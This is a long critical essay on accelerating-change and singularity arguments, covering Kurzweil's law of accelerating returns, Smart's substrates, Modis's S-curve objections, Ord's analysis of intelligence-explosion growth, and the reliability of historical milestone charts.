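# Arguments against accelerating change and ever-growing complexity as universal trends

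## What does it mean to say that change accelerates everywhere?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for present models of the future to hold. Some writers who expect it argue from what intelligent machines could do. Others argue from history that change has been speeding up since long before computers or people existed, and that the steep improvement in computing is the latest part of that trend. In this literature, accelerating change is the claim that the rate of change itself rises over time. Its most ambitious defenders add that complexity, above all the capacity to compute, rises with it and never meets a lasting limit.

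### From a remark to a law

Discussions of accelerating change usually start with a sentence from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend, a pioneer of computing, about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam was summarising a conversation, and he gave no curve, rate or date. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) presented the sentence as a quotation from von Neumann and read into it the idea that progress is exponential, meaning it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. Ulam wrote only that progress accelerates, which it could do without being exponential.

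The numbers came from computing, where Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, had observed that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip about every two years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, measured computing power per dollar instead, which let him extend the curve back to before chips existed. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, plotted 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators brought a thousandfold gain over manual methods by 1940, or one doubling every four years. The next forty years brought a millionfold gain, or one doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at one year by the late 1990s, and he projected from the curve that humanlike robots would arrive before the middle of the twenty-first century.

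Kurzweil extended the idea of accelerating change from computers to everything that evolves. He first set out this law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein found this part of the book more startling than its forecasts about machines, because Kurzweil claimed that the pace of change does not depend on any particular material or invention.

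Kurzweil (2001) stated the claim more fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. In his account, an evolutionary process uses the better methods from one stage to build the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. So do its "returns", such as speed and cost-effectiveness. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth also rises. He counts biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits and a new method takes over, producing a pattern of stacked S-curves.

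Kurzweil estimated that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right. A pace that doubles every ten years adds up to about 14,800 years' worth of progress over a century, and Kurzweil thought the doubling time was shrinking. But it is much harder to say what a year's worth of progress consists of.

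Kurzweil also expressed the feedback mathematically, in a form he repeated in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his later book. Let V be computing power per unit of money, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.

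That is slower than the growth in the historical data, where the doubling time shrank. So the 2001 essay adds N, the money spent on computing, and assumes that N also grows exponentially. Knowledge now follows dW/dt = c₂NV. If N grows as e^(gt), and k stands for c₁c₂, the solution is W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)], a "double exponential". (The solution in the essay itself contains an error, because its exponent grows only with the square of time.) The equations produce the result Kurzweil wants, but it depends on two assumptions that the algebra cannot prove: that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, and that budgets will keep growing exponentially. Both assumptions are about computers, and neither obviously applies to biological evolution.

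Even a double exponential stays finite at every date. *Machines of Loving Grace (2025)*, a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the word "singularity" to the point where a mathematical function goes to infinity. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that his curve has no such point. He expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. He considers that level transformative, but the mathematics does not single out the date.

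### Smart's sequence of substrates

John Smart, who founded the website Singularity Watch, gave the claim its most sweeping form. In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) divided the planet's history into epochs in which computing was done first by atoms and molecules, then by genes and cells, then by neurons, then by ideas, and finally by technology outside the brain. He argued that each substrate, or physical medium for computing, needed less space, time, energy and matter than the one before to carry out a given computation. Digital computers went through the same process in a single century, from mechanical parts to electromechanical ones, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

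If information processing always moves to a more efficient substrate, the limits of any one substrate do not constrain it. Smart therefore called objections based on the S-shaped growth of animal populations, or on the limits of chip miniaturisation, "astonishingly irrelevant". In a talk at Stanford University two years later, he listed eight substrates, from galaxies to artificial intelligence, and described computation as the one thing in the universe that does not slow down, according to a listener's notes (Chou, 2003, *Understanding the Singularity*). He later named the pattern STEM compression, which the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books* explains as increasing density and efficiency in the use of space, time, energy and matter.

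The 2001 essay contains no measurements for the steps before computers, and it is not clear how anyone would make them. Smart defines computation as forming an encoded internal representation of the laws or information of the outside world. A bacterium's genome and a pocket calculator might both qualify, but comparing how much energy they use to compute requires a unit of computation that applies to both, which the definition does not provide.

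### Two meanings of computational complexity

When singularity writers say that computational complexity grows, they usually mean that the most advanced systems of each era can process more information than their predecessors. Kurzweil measures this in calculations per second per thousand dollars. That is a measure of capacity, which a system can gain without becoming more intricate. In *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2004) separated complexity from what he called order, the degree to which information fits a purpose. A simpler scientific theory may have more order than the complicated one it replaces. He thought that greater order generally brings greater complexity, but not always.

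Computer scientists use the same phrase for something else. A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes computational complexity theory as basically the study of how much more of some goal you can achieve with extra computing resources. A plainer name for its subject is problem hardness, meaning how fast the computing needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

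The difference matters because capacity can grow quickly while results improve slowly, and a chart of calculations per dollar shows only capacity. If a computer solves a problem by checking every possible combination of a set of items, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. Sorting a list is far easier because the work grows only a little faster than the length of the list. If the original computer could sort a million entries, the same speed-up would let it sort a list roughly half a million times longer in the same time.

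### Four claims in one

Discussions of accelerating change often run together four claims of very different strength:

- A particular technology is speeding up.
- Human technology as a whole is speeding up.
- The same pattern runs through biological evolution and the history of the cosmos.
- The process has no limit.

The evidence for the modest claim is good for computing in the twentieth century. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. This is acceleration in a strong sense, because the percentage growth rate itself rose. Not all of his examples meet that standard. He recounts that the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later. The number of new nodes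 rose a thousandfold, but the growth rate was the same, since the total quadrupled in both periods. Anything that grows exponentially adds larger amounts over time at a constant percentage rate, so it helps to know which of the two measures a writer means by acceleration.

Moravec's history of artificial intelligence suggests that faster computing need not speed up other technology, even in a closely related field. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, described a "long stall" between 1960 and 1990. Computing became vastly cheaper in those years, but researchers' budgets for machines shrank just as fast, from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The power available to an individual AI program therefore stayed at about one million instructions per second, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect. Because the stall ended, it does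 not refute the claim that change accelerates, but it does show that a field can depend on computers and still miss three decades of their improvement. Sandberg (2018) likewise treats the faster speed of computation as clear and a long-term trend towards accelerated change as controversial.

Kurzweil replies that he expects information-based technologies to encompass all human knowledge and proficiency within several decades, and that if they do, everything else will advance at their pace. But this is one of the forecasts that the law of accelerating returns was supposed to support.

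The claim that change also accelerates in biology and the cosmos needs its own evidence. Kurzweil mentions a suggestion by Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's law was only a set of industry expectations and goals. If Isaac was right, and chipmakers kept to the schedule because their customers and suppliers had planned around it, the doubling would still be real, but we could infer nothing from it about the Cambrian explosion. As separate evidence, Kurzweil cites shrinking intervals between milestones, from billions of years for the first cells to tens of millions for major changes in the Cambrian and hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, show that he extends the series from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to intelligence saturating the universe. By that point, they argue, a generalisation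 about computer hardware has become a purpose built into nature.

An exponential curve looks the same whether its ceiling is near or far, so even a century of smooth exponential data is compatible with a ceiling less than a century ahead. Kurzweil estimates that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10⁴². A one-kilogram machine that matched the brain today and doubled its speed every year would reach that maximum in about 85 years.

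Kurzweil accepts that growth has limits. The epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. It mentions theories that would allow more, perhaps 10¹²⁰, but that is also finite, and Kurzweil gets past such limits only by speculating that a future civilisation might create and colonise other universes. The claim of growth without limit is more Smart's than Kurzweil's. Disproving it would do little to weaken Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, because a limit that is centuries away would not prevent it.

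### Two neighbouring ideas

The intelligence explosion is a separate hypothesis. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated improvement. This could happen even if technology had advanced at a constant pace for the previous ten thousand years. Accelerating change also doesn't require machines that redesign themselves.

The two ideas share a weak point, which is how strongly each gain feeds the next. Kurzweil's equations make the rate of improvement proportional to the level already reached, which produces exponential growth. The CITP post considers a case in which machine design resembles computer chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, after time T it has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than linear growth. Machines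 would then improve themselves without an intelligence explosion. The author finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, though nobody can know for sure.

Other writers use "singularity" for a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events, an idea associated with the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, later described acceleration, explosion and unpredictability as three separate schools.) Smart and Kurzweil both reject the strong form of this view, with good reason. Anyone who forecasts human-level AI for 2029 from a smooth historical curve must assume that the future is unusually predictable, at least in outline. If such forecasts failed, that would count against Kurzweil's view but not Vinge's.

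### What would count against each claim

A simple way to test for acceleration in a single technology is to choose a measure in advance, such as calculations per dollar, and see whether its doubling time lengthens and stays long. If it does, that would refute acceleration only in that technology.

Evidence against the claim that technology as a whole is accelerating would be a long period in which growth in a broad measure, such as economic output or useful inventions per researcher, was flat or falling while computers kept improving. The measure should not be one picked for its success. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, observes that innovation in limited areas often accelerates and then slows as the technology matures, and asks whether global technological society will do the same. Showing that many technologies have matured does not settle that question, because new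 ones may be replacing them, so the evidence has to show a slowdown in the total.

Two kinds of evidence could count against the biological and cosmic claim. The first is a long stretch of natural history in which the pace of change did not rise, or in which lineages became simpler about as readily as they became more complex. The second is evidence that the intervals between milestones shrink because of how people choose the milestones. The claim would then lose its main support, whatever the true history was.

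Growth without limit is the hardest claim to test by observation, because a defender can always answer a plateau by pointing to the next substrate. A better test is to compare the claim with two physical limits, the most computing that a given amount of matter and energy can perform and the most matter and energy within reach. A substrate that reached its limit and had no successor would also count against the claim, but only if the defender says beforehand how long a successor may take to appear, which Smart's 2001 essay does not do.

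## Does exponential growth always level off?

Nothing can keep doubling forever in a finite world. Critics of accelerating change often begin with this point, and Kurzweil accepts it. They disagree with him about how much growth is left and whether a new technology will be ready each time an old one reaches its limit.

### Four growth equations

The curves in this debate differ in how the speed of growth depends on the current level. In the table, A is the growing quantity, A₀ is its starting value, t is time and k is a constant that sets the speed. K is the ceiling of the S-curve, t₀ is the date when the S-curve reaches half of K, and t* is the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite.

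| Growth | Equation | Solution | Time needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | A = A₀e^(kt) | Stays the same |
| Doubly exponential | dA/dt = kA ln A | A = A₀^(e^(kt)) | Shrinks, but slowly enough that A stays finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = kA² | A = 1/[k(t* − t)] | Halves with each doubling, so A becomes infinite at t* |
| Logistic (S-curve) | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | A = K/[1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))] | Almost constant at first, then lengthens; above K/2, A never doubles again |

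Suppose the first three curves each start at 2 and first double after two years. After four years, the exponential has reached 8, the doubly exponential curve has reached 16, and the hyperbola has gone to infinity. After ten years, the exponential is at 64 and the doubly exponential curve is at about 4.3 billion, which is still finite.

The logistic equation describes growth limited by the available room. A rabbit population in a fenced field grows in proportion to its size while grass is plentiful, and more slowly as the field fills. When the population A is far below the limit K, the bracket in the equation is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential.

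In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) illustrated this with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 100 and reaches half of it in year 50. The next table compares that curve with the matching exponential and with a second S-curve that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
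|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 4.98 | 4.74 | 4.98 |
| 30 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 70 | 739 | 88 | 688 |
| 100 | 14,841 | 99 | 5,974 |

For the first twenty years, the gap between the exponential and the lower S-curve is 5% or less, which ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 50, the exponential is twice as high as the lower S-curve. The other S-curve is still within 1% of the exponential then, although it too will level off.

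The ceiling K is hard to estimate from early data. Well below K, the logistic solution is roughly Ke^(−kt₀) × e^(kt), so the data determine the product Ke^(−kt₀) but not K and the midpoint t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later gives practically the same early curve. Critics therefore cannot find a distant ceiling from early growth, but defenders also face a difficulty, because a ceiling a million times higher allows only about twenty more doublings.

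World population shows how uncertain a fitted ceiling can be. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) fitted an S-curve to twentieth-century population and got a ceiling of 9 billion people. In the 2012 chapter, he fitted another to the period from the time of Christ to 2000, and it levelled off at 1,750 billion around the year 2700. He put the uncertainty on that figure at up to 75% either way, but even the low end is far above 9 billion. He did not offer the larger number as a serious forecast.

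### Where is the knee?

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. He marked the knee on a graph, where a line that had looked nearly flat seems to turn upwards.

An exponential has no particular point where it bends sharply upward. Multiplying e^(kt) by a positive constant c gives ce^(kt) = e^(k(t + (ln c)/k)), which is the same curve moved sideways. Stretching the vertical axis of a graph therefore makes the apparent bend come earlier, and compressing the axis makes it come later. Modis drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent bend moved from time 70 to time 7. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount, an exponential is a straight line and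 the bend disappears.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but argued that growth becomes explosive once it reaches a level that transforms society. He again used the growth of the internet as his example. The early doublings interested only a few thousand scientists, while doublings at the same rate ten years later had far greater consequences.

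This is a reasonable defence of the word, but it changes what "knee" means. The date of the knee now depends on a judgement about how many nodes, or calculations per second, it takes to change the world. That judgement requires evidence about what people do with the technology, which the growth curve doesn't provide.

### Is only a tenfold rise left?

Modis argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. He uses "knee" in its practical sense, the point where growth begins to have a serious effect on society, and places it at about a tenth of the curve's ceiling. If Kurzweil is right that technology is now at its knee, it can grow only about tenfold before it levels off.

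Modis briefly explains both parts of the estimate in *There Will Be No Singularity*. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, a gap Modis thinks is difficult to overlook. A trend that still looks exponential should therefore be below 13% of its ceiling, with at least a sevenfold rise to come. The upper limit comes from an analogy with infant mortality. A tree seedling below a tenth of its final height may be eaten by rabbits or trodden on, and Modis holds that a growth process below a tenth of its final size likewise cannot matter much to society. On this view, a trend that already matters has at most a tenfold rise left.

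Only the analogy limits future growth. The comparison of curves sets a minimum for the ceiling, so a trend that still looks exponential could have a ceiling seven times its current level or seven million times. The analogy is also the weaker argument, because a seedling's chance of survival is little evidence of whether a technology can be important while still far from its limits.

Kurzweil's own illustration in *The Six Epochs* fits Modis's argument. A man sees lily pads covering less than 1% of his lake, goes on holiday, and returns after seven doublings to find the lake covered and his fish dead. The pads kill the fish by covering the lake, so their effect depends on how close they are to their limit. Computing can have large effects well before it nears any limit. Kurzweil also recalls that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a machine five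 years later. The machine only had to play better than Kasparov, regardless of how much faster computers could still become.

Modis supported his estimate with three historical cases, but the numbers depend heavily on where he places the knee:

| Case | Share of the ceiling at the knee, 2006 essay | Share of the ceiling at the knee, 2012 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 28%, or 8% with an earlier knee | 8% |
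| US oil production, cumulative | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per chip | 3% | about 12.5% |

Modis concluded in 2006 that less than a thirtyfold rise remains after the knee, though he generously allowed for up to a hundredfold. In 2012 he lowered the maximum to fourteenfold. The transistor case cannot support either estimate, because Modis did not derive the transistor ceiling from the data. He used Moore's expectation of five more chip generations in the 2006 essay and three in the 2012 chapter, treated the present as the knee both times, and calculated from these assumptions what percentage of the ceiling had been reached. In the 2012 chapter he also constrained the S-curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s.

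Even if the factor is right, the conclusion depends on when the knee occurs. In the 2006 essay, Modis supposed, while doubting it, that supercomputers would keep improving exponentially until 2045 and reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second. He then allowed less than a hundredfold further growth and put the final ceiling below 10²⁵, though a hundredfold rise would give 6 × 10²⁵. Both figures are far below the 10⁵⁰ that Kurzweil discusses, but this scenario includes all the growth Kurzweil expects before his singularity. Modis can rule out that growth only if the knee is close to the present, and he has no independent way of showing that it is.

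The claim that growth must follow a logistic curve when it stops being exponential is also too strong. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes alternatives. If something caps the amount added each year, growth becomes linear. If a civilisation uses up the resources of its own solar system and spreads outwards, the resources within its reach grow roughly with the cube of time. Both are slower than exponential growth, but neither levels off.

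Modis is right that a good exponential fit does not rule out a nearby ceiling. But finding the ceiling requires studying whatever limits the growth, such as the amount of oil in the ground or the size of an atom. Kurzweil estimated that the limits of matter and energy in general would become an issue only "within a couple of centuries".

### Stacked S-curves and new substrates

Kurzweil's main reply to the S-curve argument is that a limit stops only one method, and growth continues on a new S-curve when another method replaces it. Computing has already changed methods four times. In 2001 Kurzweil expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019. He thought three-dimensional circuits were most likely to come next, and he also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing.

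Smart's longer sequence of substrates supports the same reply and has the same weakness. Both series show that earlier limits were overcome, but we cannot infer from them how many more will be.

Successive S-curves also need not add up to an exponential. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years. If each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, the total grows about tenfold per decade, with small waves around the trend. If each adds only as much as the one before it, the total grows in a straight line. If each adds half as much as the one before it, the total levels off even though new technologies keep arriving. Kurzweil's argument therefore requires each technology to improve on the last by a similar proportion at regular intervals, which is a much stronger requirement than new technologies continuing to arrive.

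Kurzweil gives a reason to expect a replacement when a technology stalls. Besides the feedback from better tools, he points to human ingenuity and changing markets, which keep producing new options. He calls these resources "relatively unbounded". They explain why people will look hard for a replacement and be well equipped to find one. But whether a cheap enough and good enough replacement exists depends on physics and engineering.

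Kurzweil came close to conceding this in his reply to Kelly, where he wrote that before extending an exponential, you must check that the technologies needed to sustain it "are available and will not saturate". If this check is necessary, the law of accelerating returns cannot guarantee a successor technology, because someone has to identify the successor before relying on the law.

Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another but argues that a larger S-curve encloses them. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, in three waves. He also expects a lull between successive S-curves, about as long as the period of fast growth. A singularity would then be unlikely by mid-century even if new technologies arrive.

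Modis models a technology's growth as a large S-curve made up of smaller ones, one for each product cycle. In his model the smaller curves last longest around the middle of the larger one, so when cycles begin to shorten, the technology is past its midpoint. He estimates that if computer models change three times as often as they once did, the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil, by contrast, takes shrinking intervals between innovations as a sign of acceleration.

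Modis applied the rule to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest and the next two versions only a little over half as long, so he placed XP at the midpoint and expected the process to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 appeared in July 2015 and Windows 11 in October 2021, more than six years later and a longer gap than XP's. The midpoint would have to move to a later date under Modis's own rule. Release schedules also depend on a company's commercial plans, so they are a poor guide to how much a technology can still improve.

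Modis also expected a lull in the growth of the internet, which did not appear. He wrote that the rush was over for the time being and that a decade of slow growth could reasonably follow. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a single S-curve closely to the number of internet users from 1992 to 2020. They project that the number will approach saturation only after 2035. Modis was right that growth would level off, but he expected the first pause much too early.

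Jin and colleagues mainly studied artificial intelligence, modelling its growth as the sum of several logistic curves. In a count of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, they found three waves, with midpoints around 1957, 1993 and 2024. A count of AI papers from 2008 to 2023 also gave a midpoint around 2024 for the present wave, which is built on deep learning. They expect this wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 if no fundamental breakthrough starts another.

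The model fits the past data very well, and far better than a plain exponential. However, Jin and colleagues also tried a formula from the study of financial crashes, in which growth accelerates in waves towards a critical date. After a standard penalty for extra parameters, their own model scored 168.6 and the crash formula 168.9, where lower is better. The past data therefore hardly favour a curve that flattens over one that keeps accelerating towards a critical date.

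The forecast has the same weakness as Modis's population curves. The data stop in 2023, just before the estimated midpoint, so the slowdown is predicted from data collected before it begins. The count also measures only how many notable systems people build, not what those systems can do. A field could produce fewer notable systems each year while each one improved on the last by a wider margin.

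The estimated waves also count less against Kurzweil's view than the conclusion suggests. Their ceilings are about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, so each wave was much larger than the one before. On this measure, AI has so far behaved like a series of S-curves whose total keeps accelerating. Three waves are too few to establish a rule, and the model cannot predict a fourth.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

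Other writers have asked how fast growth must be to reach infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, and that infinity is much harder to reach than the usual equations suggest once one allows for the time each improvement takes.

He begins with growth of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the growth rate at level A. Growing by a small amount dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time needed to grow from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) between those limits. For f(A) = A², the integral is finite, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. For f(A) = A ln A, the integral is infinite, so A grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity.

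These equations treat improvement as continuous, but a real feedback loop takes time. A person or machine has to design a better system, build it and put it to work before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, however short, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is also finite, no matter how fast the gains grow.

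Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth loop and ΔAₙ the improvement it produces. The growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, so that infinitely many loops fit into a limited time, and
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite, so that the improvements have no ceiling.

Even very large gains per loop cannot produce a singularity if the loops shorten too slowly. If the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time, even if each loop multiplies A by 2^A. But if the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite, and improvements of just 1/n per loop are enough for A to reach infinity.

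The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described the most familiar case in 1985. Suppose that computer speeds double every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years, and computing speed is then infinite.

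The arithmetic is correct, but the twenty-first doubling would have to take about one minute. In that minute the machines would need to invent a faster chip, manufacture it and move their work onto it. Ord also notes that keeping Moore's law going has required more and more researchers and capital, while Solomonoff's example assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last.

The generation time will probably reach a minimum. In Ord's examples of feedback loops in AI, a new method of making chips takes decades, a better way of training models takes months, and a change to the software around a model takes seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of useful changes. If every loop improves the system by a fixed percentage, he expects growth to speed up while the loops get shorter, continue exponentially at a faster rate once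 they reach their minimum length, and finally level off in an S-curve.

Kurzweil doubted that growth could become infinite. Ord found that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil preferred the A log A equation because it avoided infinity. He asked how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. The essay *singularity as phase transition* (2011) calls it curious that Kurzweil derives formulas for hyperbolic growth in the appendix to his 2005 book and promptly dismisses them for the same reason. Ord's theorem therefore counts against Solomonoff's scenario but leaves Kurzweil's forecast largely untouched. It also gives little reassurance about the speed of change, because AI that made research only ten times faster would still deliver a decade of progress every year.

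Whether growth levels off can also depend on the choice of measure. In Ord's example, a machine that succeeds 90%, then 99%, then 99.9% of the time seems to be approaching a ceiling, but its average number of attempts between failures rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and becomes infinite if the machine ever reaches 100%. Similarly, a steady rise in a player's chess rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Anyone who reports that a technology is accelerating, or has stopped, needs to explain why the chosen scale is the one that matters.

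## Are the lists of historical milestones good evidence?

For most of the past, Kurzweil's evidence of acceleration is a list of milestones, the events that a list-maker counts as major breaks in cosmic, biological or human history. He relies on a list because there are no records of the pace of change in the Cambrian or the Stone Age like those engineers kept of computer speed.

### How the chart works

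In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plots each milestone as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so the origin of life and the invention of the computer fit on the same page. The points lie close to a straight line, with gaps between milestones of hundreds of millions of years at one end and decades at the other. Kurzweil reads this as continual acceleration, with technology taking over smoothly from biology.

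If the line rises at 45 degrees, each gap is a fixed fraction f of the age, because gap = f × age gives log(gap) = log(age) + log f. For example, if f is one half and a milestone happened 1,000 years ago, the next two happened 500 and 250 years ago.

Modis drew up a list of 28 milestones, which Kurzweil also plotted, running from the Big Bang to the internet. Its dates, reprinted in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022), follow this rule closely. In 26 of the 27 gaps, the wait for the next milestone was between 35% and 75% of the milestone's age, and the average over all 27 was 53%. The list therefore has roughly one milestone for every halving of the distance to the present. The scatter around the rule is hard to see on axes that cover eight or more powers of ten.

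If milestones had come every thousand years and someone had listed them all, the points would form a horizontal line. The sloping line therefore needs an explanation beyond the choice of axes, and faster change is only one possibility.

### The same line in any year

Suppose someone in the year 2000 lists events from 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years earlier, and someone in the year 1000 did the same.

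| Age of event in years | Gap before the next event | Date on the list made in 2000 | Date on the list made in 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | about 98,000 BC | about 99,000 BC |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | about 8000 BC | about 9000 BC |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1000 | about 1 BC |
| 100 | 90 | 1900 | 900 |
| 10 | none yet | 1990 | 990 |

Every gap is 90% of the age, so both people plot the same line and conclude that change has been accelerating up to their own day. But the later list has no events between 8000 BC and the year 1000, so it omits the three that were crowded together at the end of the earlier list.

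In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, it would have seemed to place the singularity in 1800. Kelly gave no list of milestones from Franklin's time, but one would be a useful test. If writers in 1800 did not crowd their milestones into the late eighteenth century, the crowding of recent milestones on modern lists would be better evidence that something has changed.

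The line shows hyperbolic growth, which is faster than the exponential growth Kelly describes. When each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of their age, milestones arrive at a rate proportional to 1/age. This rate becomes infinite at age zero, which is the date the chart is drawn.

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum accepted Kurzweil's trends in computing but noticed that the milestone chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil answered by email that nobody can validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes, since a logarithmic scale of age cannot continue into the future. In his later reply to Kelly, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the charts were only meant to show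 that acceleration had taken place.

He is right that the chart cannot be used for forecasting, but Drum only extended it over thirty years that had already passed. If the line describes history, it should fit those years too, but the inventions it implied for them did not appear.

Kurzweil said that a valid extrapolation needs ordinary calendar time on the horizontal axis. He pointed to another of his charts, which shows how long communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use. This is better evidence than a list of milestones because people can count telephones without judging whether the telephone mattered as much as photosynthesis. But the chart covers little more than a century of one industry, so it is not evidence of acceleration in biology or the cosmos.

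None of this rules out a sudden transformation. When Kelly republished his essay in 2026, a reader commented that the rules by which a society is organised can change abruptly, whatever the rate of change beforehand. Kelly appears to have replied, agreeing that such a shift could happen any day.

### What list-makers remember

People know more about recent events than about distant ones, and this alone could produce Kurzweil's line. If important events have always happened at a steady rate of c per year, and the chance that a list-maker includes an event of age a is k/a, then the expected number of listed events between age a and age 2a is the integral of ck/a over that range, which is ck ln 2. This number doesn't depend on a, so a steady history would be expected to produce a list with equal numbers of events per doubling of age.

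The same chart could also come from a history that really accelerated and a list-maker who forgot nothing. The points depend on how often important events happen multiplied by how likely list-makers are to include them, and the chart cannot separate the two. Nobody has measured how quickly events drop out of such lists, so the k/a rule is only an illustration. But anyone who uses the chart as evidence of acceleration has to show that forgetting is too weak to matter.

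Modis himself wrote that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern of his milestones. He included the passage in his 2012 chapter over the editor's "vehement objections", and quotes it in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An acquaintance had told him that he should have listed Facebook, since it was just as important as the internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the internet was.

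He now answers that people should remember events of the very highest importance even after 700,000 years. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance anyway, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten many of those. This second answer is reasonable, but if only the past five or six centuries count, the list is no longer evidence of a law that covers biology and the cosmos.

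### What counts as a milestone?

A list-maker has to choose events as well as remember them. In the article *I Robot*, P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked the choices in Kurzweil's chart and said that Kurzweil's claims "do not hold up to even casually critical examination". The chart plots mammals, primates and humans as successive innovations. Myers pointed out that biologists can find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows, so the ancestors of cows kept pace with ours for the first few billion years of the chart.

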